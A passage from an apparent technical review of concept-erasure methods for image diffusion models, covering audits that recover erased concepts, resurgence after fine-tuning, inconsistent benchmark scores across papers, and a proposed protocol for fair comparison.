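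The direction has to be the right one, though. With the better of the two layer rules, the audit's own directions had an average detection rate of 40 percent, compared with 4 percent for directions for a different concept and 2 percent for random ones. This rules out that any strong disturbance brings the concept back. It doesn't show how much of the information about cats came from the weights and how much from the direction, and Shi and colleagues leave that open. Comparing with a model trained from the start without cats would help, but training one at Stable Diffusion's scale is very expensive.

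A failure to recover a concept can just as easily be mistaken for proof that it is gone. Monet's style scored zero after all six edits, but his brushwork came back when Shi and colleagues replaced the sparse direction with the plain average difference between activations. Van Gogh's came back too. The choice of features also matters for objects. In a separate comparison on cats after UCE, features picked by SAeUron's score brought back a cat in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 for the features the audit chose.

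Some of the detections aren't whole objects either. Images just below the detector's cutoff included cat fur filling the frame with no cat, and box-shaped buildings where a truck should have been. Bicycle detection reached 100 percent after four of the edits, but repeated bicycle frames had replaced the person the prompt asked for. For Seurat, the score depended on whether the detector could choose the label "pointillism", so the detector may have responded to dots more than to Seurat.

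Human ratings of images from the cat and UCE audit are more reassuring. Three people recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images made with the direction, 2 of 20 made with the random control and 18 of 20 from the original model. In 10 of the 20 images made with the direction, the rest of the scene was also right. The direction can therefore restore a recognisable cat in a sensible picture, although the detection rates don't show how often.

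### Concepts that return after later training

Fine-tuning can bring a concept back without changes to the prompt or the activations. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning aimed at reversing the edit restored objects that ESD and UCE had removed, with high visual quality. This is evidence that the edits are shallow, but it has the same weakness as SAE-Audit if the training supplies the concept, because people routinely teach image models new subjects from a handful of pictures.

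In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues avoid much of this problem. They removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on seemingly unrelated images, as a developer might when adding a feature or improving quality. The fine-tuning was not meant to recover the removed concepts, but they sometimes came back, which the paper calls concept resurgence.

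This result is the hardest of these to explain unless the model had kept the concept. Pictures unrelated to the target can't teach the model to draw it, although these were only "seemingly" unrelated and may have had some hidden overlap with it. A likely explanation is that the edit shifted the weights slightly but left the ability in place, and ordinary training happened to undo part of the shift.

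### When suppression may be enough

A company that hosts the model can reasonably object that these audits matter little, because customers who only type prompts can't do what the auditors did. SAE-Audit also requires the original model, and anyone who has that can generate the concept without the edited copy. The company can also run a safety checker on every image. The European Union's rule on intimate images supports this objection, since it also concerns a system's output and safeguards.

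On this view, avoidance may even be the better choice. In tests by Lu and colleagues, UCE, an avoidance method, kept unrelated concepts in 75 percent of images, compared with 52 percent for gradient ascent, which removes concepts more deeply. Deeper removal would give a hosted service worse images in exchange for protection against attacks that its users can't carry out.

The argument is weaker for services that let customers upload a picture for the model to edit or fill in, because the picture can supply visual context that a typed prompt doesn't. The argument fails for open-weight models, where complete removal would help, though users could still train the concept back in with new pictures.

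Concept resurgence also affects hosted models, because the company's own updates bring the concept back. Passing a removal test before an update is weak evidence that the concept is still absent afterwards, so the company has to repeat the test each time it fine-tunes the model.

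## Why one method gets different scores in different papers, and what a fair comparison needs

SAeUron averaged 97.9 percent for styles on UnlearnCanvas, higher than any of the nine methods Cywiński and Deja compared it with. In *RASteer*, it reduced nudity detections from the unedited model's 612 to 372, and only SPM left more. Li and colleagues, who developed CeFlune, found that SAeUron had an erasure rate of 100 percent for all six of their targets. But the images it generated from COCO captions had almost nothing to do with those captions, with a mean CLIP score of 14.1, compared with 25.8 for the unedited model.

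The two reruns differ most on Van Gogh. Wu and colleagues found his style in 98.8 percent of SAeUron's images, and other painters' styles also survived. Li and colleagues found it in none, but their model could no longer draw an apple, a cup, a sofa, a bicycle or a dog. The results differed this much even though both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SAeUron's officially released code or weights.

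### What could have gone wrong with SAeUron

The gap may come from the base model, because UnlearnCanvas supplies a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the styles and objects in the test. The model version alone doesn't explain the gap, since Wu and colleagues also ran SAeUron on ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Van Gogh's style remained in 99.6 percent of images. But the fine-tuning could matter, because it may have given each style a more uniform look that a single feature can capture.

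The autoencoder's training data probably matters more. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on every concept they later removed, and removal worked only about half the time for styles left out of training. Snoopy and parachutes are not in UnlearnCanvas. Training a new autoencoder takes more than a day, but Li and colleagues list 31 minutes for removing parachutes with SAeUron. They also list 52.45 million parameters, exactly the size of one of the original autoencoders. So they probably either reused a published autoencoder or left training out of the reported time. But Van Gogh is one of the UnlearnCanvas styles, so missing training data can't fully explain the Van Gogh result.

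The remaining explanation is the settings. Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of $-1$ for styles and tuned it between $-1$ and $-30$ for each object, so there is no general default for Snoopy or a parachute. A multiplier that is too weak would leave the target in the image, as happened in Wu and colleagues' test, and one that is too strong would ruin images, as happened in Li and colleagues' test.

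But pictures of apples would get worse only if the suppressed features were active in them too. One possible cause is the cutoff for choosing features. Of 20,480 features, a cutoff at the 99.99th percentile selects about two, while one at the 99th selects about 205. Another possible cause is a bug. Without the exact settings, nobody can tell which of these happened, so neither figure can safely be attributed to SAeUron itself.

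### Which body parts count as nudity

Even when two methods run in the same pipeline, which one scores better can depend on which body parts are counted. In *RASteer*, 326 of the 612 detections for the unedited model are feet, bellies and armpits. The table separates these from female breasts, genitalia and buttocks, and male breasts make up the rest of each total.

| Method | All detections | Feet, bellies and armpits | Female breasts, genitalia and buttocks |
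|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 612 | 326 | 243 |
| SAeUron | 372 | 218 | 132 |
| ESD-x | 274 | 173 | 80 |
| UCE | 130 | 67 | 63 |
| ESD-u | 113 | 87 | 18 |
| MACE | 100 | 72 | 25 |
| RECE | 83 | 61 | 15 |
| CASteer | 24 | 6 | 17 |
| RASteer | 13 | 3 | 10 |

CASteer does far better than RECE on total detections but slightly worse on the narrower count. ESD-u has almost five times CASteer's total, yet it is nearly level with both methods on the narrower count. RASteer ranks first on both measures, but its lead over RECE shrinks from 70 detections on the total to 5 on the narrower count. Counts this small also vary by chance. If detections occur independently, a count of 15 could easily have been 11 or 19 with different starting noise.

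The narrower count is closer to what most people mean by nudity. Because the wider count also includes feet, bellies and armpits, it mostly measures how much the edit changes pictures of people. CASteer reduced the count for those three body parts from 326 to 6, which could mean that people now wear more clothes or that fewer people appear. Someone who wants ordinary beach photographs might consider either change damage.

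The two counts can move in opposite directions. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports tests on an autoregressive image model, which builds an image in stages instead of denoising it. On that model, UCE reduced total detections from 1,042 to 646, but most of the drop was in armpit detections, and detections of female breasts, genitalia and buttocks rose from 303 to 344. ESD-u left fewer total detections than RECE (296 against 549), the reverse of their order on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

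The baseline also differs between papers. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the full I2P set, the body-part counts in *Selective Amnesia* (2023) add up to 809. Gong and colleagues found 646. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports only 209, because it leaves out feet, bellies and armpits and counts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.75. If an edited model still produced 100 detections, that would be an 88 percent reduction in nudity from the first baseline but a 52 percent reduction from the last.

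The paper with the total of 209 lists 49 detections of male genitalia, while *Selective Amnesia* lists 6. A stricter threshold can only lower a count, so the two papers must also have used different detector versions or generation settings, unless one table has its columns mixed up.

Other papers use different thresholds, such as 0.6 in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) and 0.45 in Li and colleagues' tests. Both papers count feet as nudity, so a picture of someone barefoot can be scored as a failed removal.

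A manual check for *Selective Amnesia* found that NudeNet also often labelled body parts with the wrong sex. Several methods seem to remove female nudity much better than male nudity, and these labelling errors could explain some of that difference.

### How much damage is acceptable

Li and colleagues' main table for Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares 16 methods by mean erasure rate over six concepts and mean CLIP score on 200 COCO captions. Ten of the methods are worse on both measures than some other method in the table. The other six are listed below, with each one's worst result on any single concept. CPE, which this report has not yet described, adds small trained gates to the attention layers. The gates are meant to act only on the target concept.

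| Method | Mean erasure rate | Mean CLIP score | Lowest erasure rate | Lowest CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron | 100.0 | 14.07 | 100.0 | 12.83 |
| CeFlune | 96.8 | 24.57 | 88.0 | 19.58 |
| STEREO | 96.3 | 24.74 | 87.5 | 24.17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 93.5 | 25.25 | 83.0 | 23.65 |
| ConceptPrune | 88.2 | 25.56 | 74.5 | 25.20 |
| CPE | 82.4 | 25.82 | 13.0 | 25.77 |

Which method has the highest erasure rate depends on the lowest mean CLIP score one will accept. The unedited model scores 25.75. With no minimum, the best method is SAeUron, but it ruins the images. With a minimum of 24.5 it is CeFlune, at 25.0 AdvUnlearn, at 25.5 ConceptPrune and at 25.7 CPE. Moving the minimum by little more than one point produces four different winners, and nobody has established what a one-point drop means to someone looking at the images.

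CeFlune's lead over STEREO is also small. It is half a percentage point, or 6 of 1,200 images (200 for each of six concepts), which could easily be due to chance.

Averages hide large differences between concepts. When CeFlune removed parachutes, its CLIP score fell to 19.58, compared with a mean of 25.57 for the other five concepts. RECE's score fell similarly, to 17.59, when it removed tench, a fish. CPE removed the four objects almost perfectly without lowering the CLIP score, but removed Van Gogh's style from only 13 percent of images. Its modest average therefore understates how well it removes objects.

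If every concept has to reach the limit separately, CeFlune drops out. STEREO wins at a limit of 24.0, and ConceptPrune at 24.5.

A different measure of damage changes the ranking again. ConceptPrune does well on COCO captions, but after it removed Van Gogh's style, a classifier failed to find the requested style in 39.2 percent of images meant to imitate five other painters. For AdvUnlearn, the figure was 27.2 percent. An illustrator would probably care more about these failure rates than about results on COCO's everyday scenes.

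### Three answers for Van Gogh

The choice of classifier affects style scores as much as the choice of body parts affects nudity scores. Zhang and colleagues, who developed double projections, also removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares the percentage of images in which each team still found the style.

| Test | Unedited | ESD | UCE | RECE | SAeUron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
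| Zhang and colleagues | 63.0 | 8.5 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | 100.0 | 10.0 | 56.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 99.6 | 37.1 (ESD-x) | 73.3 | 47.1 | 98.8 |

UCE looks excellent in one test and poor in the other two, partly because the teams differed in how strictly they looked for the style. Li and colleagues used a classifier of artists and counted Van Gogh as present if his name was anywhere among its ten best guesses, so even a faint resemblance counted. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to compare images with a set of text labels for each artist. This method missed the style in 37 percent of the unedited model's images, so it will also miss traces of the style that remain after an edit.

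CLIP's classification of an image depends on the labels available. If the list has only a few painters, CLIP assigns every picture to one of them, even a picture in no particular style. This may explain a strange result from Wu and colleagues' tests on SDXL. After ESD-x removed Rembrandt's style, CLIP labelled 99.6 percent of the Van Gogh images correctly, but only 0.4 percent of the Picasso images and 22.9 percent of the Hokusai images. The Van Gogh images also had an FID of 525 against the original model's, a huge change. Most likely the model had collapsed and was producing some texture that CLIP labelled "Van Gogh" whatever the prompt, so the 99.6 percent score is probably not evidence that the model retained Van Gogh's style.

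Scores for object removal depend on whether an object counts as present only when it is the classifier's top guess, or whenever it is among the top five. Zhang and colleagues count only the top guess, and describe their protocol as stricter than earlier ones that used the top five. It is stricter for retained concepts but more lenient for the target, because a half-erased church that ranks second to "monastery" counts as removed. They partly make up for this by merging lookalike classes.

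Measures of general quality can also mislead. Wu and colleagues computed FID against the unedited model's own images, so a method that changes nothing gets a perfect score of zero. SPM had the best FID in *RASteer*, at 2.57, but left 608 of the 612 nudity detections.

CLIP scores can't be compared directly across papers either. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 31.3 on COCO captions in the UCE paper and 25.8 in Li and colleagues' test, a bigger difference than most edits make. An edited model's score is only meaningful next to the unedited model's score from the same test.

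### Tuning, prompts and chance

Authors know their own method best and usually spend the most time on it. Running every competitor at its default settings can still be unfair, because defaults suit the model and concept they were chosen for. RASteer's nudity count varied between 4 and 16 for steering strengths from 2 to 4, so a competitor's poor score may only mean that nobody adjusted its settings.

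Wu and colleagues did fairly little tuning. They set one steering strength for each base model instead of adjusting it for each concept. They also kept the simpler rule of steering every layer, even though they found that steering only the lower and middle layers removed Snoopy and Van Gogh equally well and changed other images less.

Giving all methods identical settings is also unfair. *Empty SPACE* reports that on SDXL, SPACE worked better with "nude woman" as the target and "woman with clothes" as the anchor, but UCE got worse with the same words. A comparison using that pair would favour SPACE, while the plain word "nudity" might favour UCE. A fair comparison needs to use the best wording for each method, chosen after trying the same number of wordings for each.

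Copying competitors' scores from an earlier paper, as Cywiński and Deja did, avoids the risk of running someone else's method badly. It's reasonable when a benchmark fixes the base model, prompts and classifiers, as UnlearnCanvas does. It doesn't work for nudity on I2P, where even the unedited model's count varies between papers.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the base model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Van Gogh's style remained in 32.9 percent of images with RASteer and 47.1 percent with RECE. On version 2.1, it remained only slightly more often with RECE (22.1 percent, against 18.3 with RASteer), and RECE preserved the three other painters' styles better, so someone who saw only those results could reasonably prefer RECE.

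The choice of prompts also affects scores in less visible ways. Li and colleagues screened prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which favours prompts with a strong, direct link to the target and suits that model better than any other. The unedited model still missed the target in 14 percent of the final images, and in 32 percent of those for tench, presumably because some prompts had passed the screening by luck. A method that erased nothing would therefore score an erasure rate of about 14 percent on this test.

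*Empty SPACE* uses 142 I2P prompts related to nudity, while Gandikota and colleagues used all 4,703. The smaller set takes less compute and is more focused, but it leaves out prompts that unexpectedly produce nudity. The paper also uses 285 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell that suit Stable Diffusion 1.5. A low success rate for those prompts on SDXL would be weak evidence of resistance, since nobody optimised them for it.

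Scores also vary by chance. Cywiński and Deja averaged SAeUron's scores over five random seeds, and *Empty SPACE* uses three, but many papers give a single figure. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations for ESD and two other methods, but not for UCE and double projections, because those edits are deterministic. The edited weights are the same every time, but the images still depend on the starting noise. Both methods left churches in 4 percent of images. If that is 4 images out of 100, as seems likely from the whole-number percentages, the true rate could be from about 1 to 10 percent.

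Some discrepancies are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that UCE reduced accuracy on retained objects by 23.9 percentage points on FLUX, compared with 0.6 for double projections. But their table lists a 2.2-point reduction for UCE, and 23.9 is the percentage of images in which the removed object remained. UCE therefore lost about four times as much accuracy as double projections, rather than the forty times implied by the text.

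### Composite scores

Combining removal and preservation into a single score makes methods easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how much weight each one gets. UnlearnCanvas papers often average the removal accuracy with the two retention accuracies, so preservation counts twice as much as removal. An unedited model that drew everything correctly would score 0 for removal and 100 on both retention measures, for an average of 66.7. On objects, ESD averages 64.1 and UCE 56.1, both lower than the unedited model would score.

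Giving removal and preservation equal weight changes how methods rank. Cywiński and Deja do this in their test of successive removals by first averaging the two retention scores. Applied to single objects, equal weighting puts ESD (71.1) ahead of Concept Ablation (66.4), while the three-way average puts Concept Ablation ahead, 72.9 to 64.1. SalUn and SAeUron rank first and second under both, so a composite score can still show which methods are clearly best.

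A harmonic mean is harder to game. For a removal score $E$ and a preservation score $R$, both between 0 and 1, it is

$$H=\frac{2ER}{E+R}.$$

If either score is zero, $H$ is zero, so an unedited model with perfect preservation scores zero. But this only works if total failure gives a score of zero, and with CLIP it doesn't. SAeUron's CLIP score of 14.07 in Li and colleagues' test is 55 percent of the unedited model's, even though the pictures are useless. With $E=1$ and $R=0.55$, the harmonic mean is 0.71. Forget-Me-Not removed 45 percent of the targets and left the CLIP score almost unchanged, but its harmonic mean is only 0.62.

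Reporting the scores separately is safer than trying to fix the combined score by rescaling CLIP so that pictures unrelated to their captions get zero. The rescaled result depends on where the zero point is set, and an author can choose that after seeing the results.

### Comparing whole curves

Most methods have a setting that removes more of the concept but also does more damage to other concepts, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. In the original ESD experiments, setting $\eta$ to 1, 3 and 10 removed 83, 88 and 92 percent of nudity, and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7, 14 and 34 percent.

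Suppose a new method achieves 90 percent removal with 20 percent damage. Its paper could truthfully claim much better removal than ESD at $\eta=1$, or much less damage than ESD at $\eta=10$. But linear interpolation between ESD's results at $\eta=3$ and $\eta=10$ gives about 89 percent removal at the same 20 percent damage, so the real improvement would be about one percentage point.

Plotting a curve from several settings of each method shows the trade-off between removing the target and doing damage. If plotting curves takes too much work, evaluators can adjust the methods until they all do the same amount of damage and then compare how much of the target remains.

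### A protocol for a fair test

A comparison that avoids these problems would need the following:

1. **The same starting point.** All methods edit the same copy of the base model, and evaluators generate images with the same prompts, starting noise, sampler and guidance scale. The prompts include some that describe the target without naming it, as in EMMA, and nobody screens them on only one of the models under test. A second base model shows whether the order holds.

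2. **Equal tuning.** Every method gets the same number of attempts, on concepts and prompts that don't appear in the final test. Equal attempts don't mean equal computation. At Li and colleagues' timings, ten settings for six concepts would take 84 seconds with UCE and about 3,200 hours with AdvUnlearn. Where the full search is unaffordable, the paper should say which methods got less of it.

3. **Matched damage.** Evaluators publish the whole curve or fix a limit on damage before they see any results. The limit applies to each target separately, and to related concepts as well as COCO captions. The unedited model appears in every table.

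4. **Enough images.** Several seeds and confidence intervals show which differences are real. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between erasure rates of 96.8 and 96.3 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs roughly 21,000 independent images per method. With the 1,200 that Li and colleagues used, the honest result is a tie.

5. **More than one detector.** For nudity, the paper reports each body part separately and publishes the detector's confidence for every detection. Other people can then apply their own threshold and definition without generating the images again.

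6. **Human checks.** *D-Scope* (2026) has a useful model for these. People labelled images as nude, non-nude or uncertain by looking at the picture and not at the prompt, because generated images don't always follow their prompts. The test set included 40 deliberately difficult images, such as swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs. For concept erasure, the same people should also say whether the picture is still coherent.

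7. **Stated access for attacks.** For each attack, the paper says whether the attacker can see the edited weights, change the starting noise or supply a picture, and how many tries count as one attempt. At least one attack should come from people who didn't develop any of the defences.

8. **Full costs.** These include preparation, memory, storage and extra time per image. RECE took 3.4 seconds to remove nudity in its original paper and 34 minutes to remove parachutes in Li and colleagues' test, so the paper also has to say what the clock covered. For SAeUron, the time should include training the autoencoder, divided by the number of concepts that the same autoencoder can really remove.
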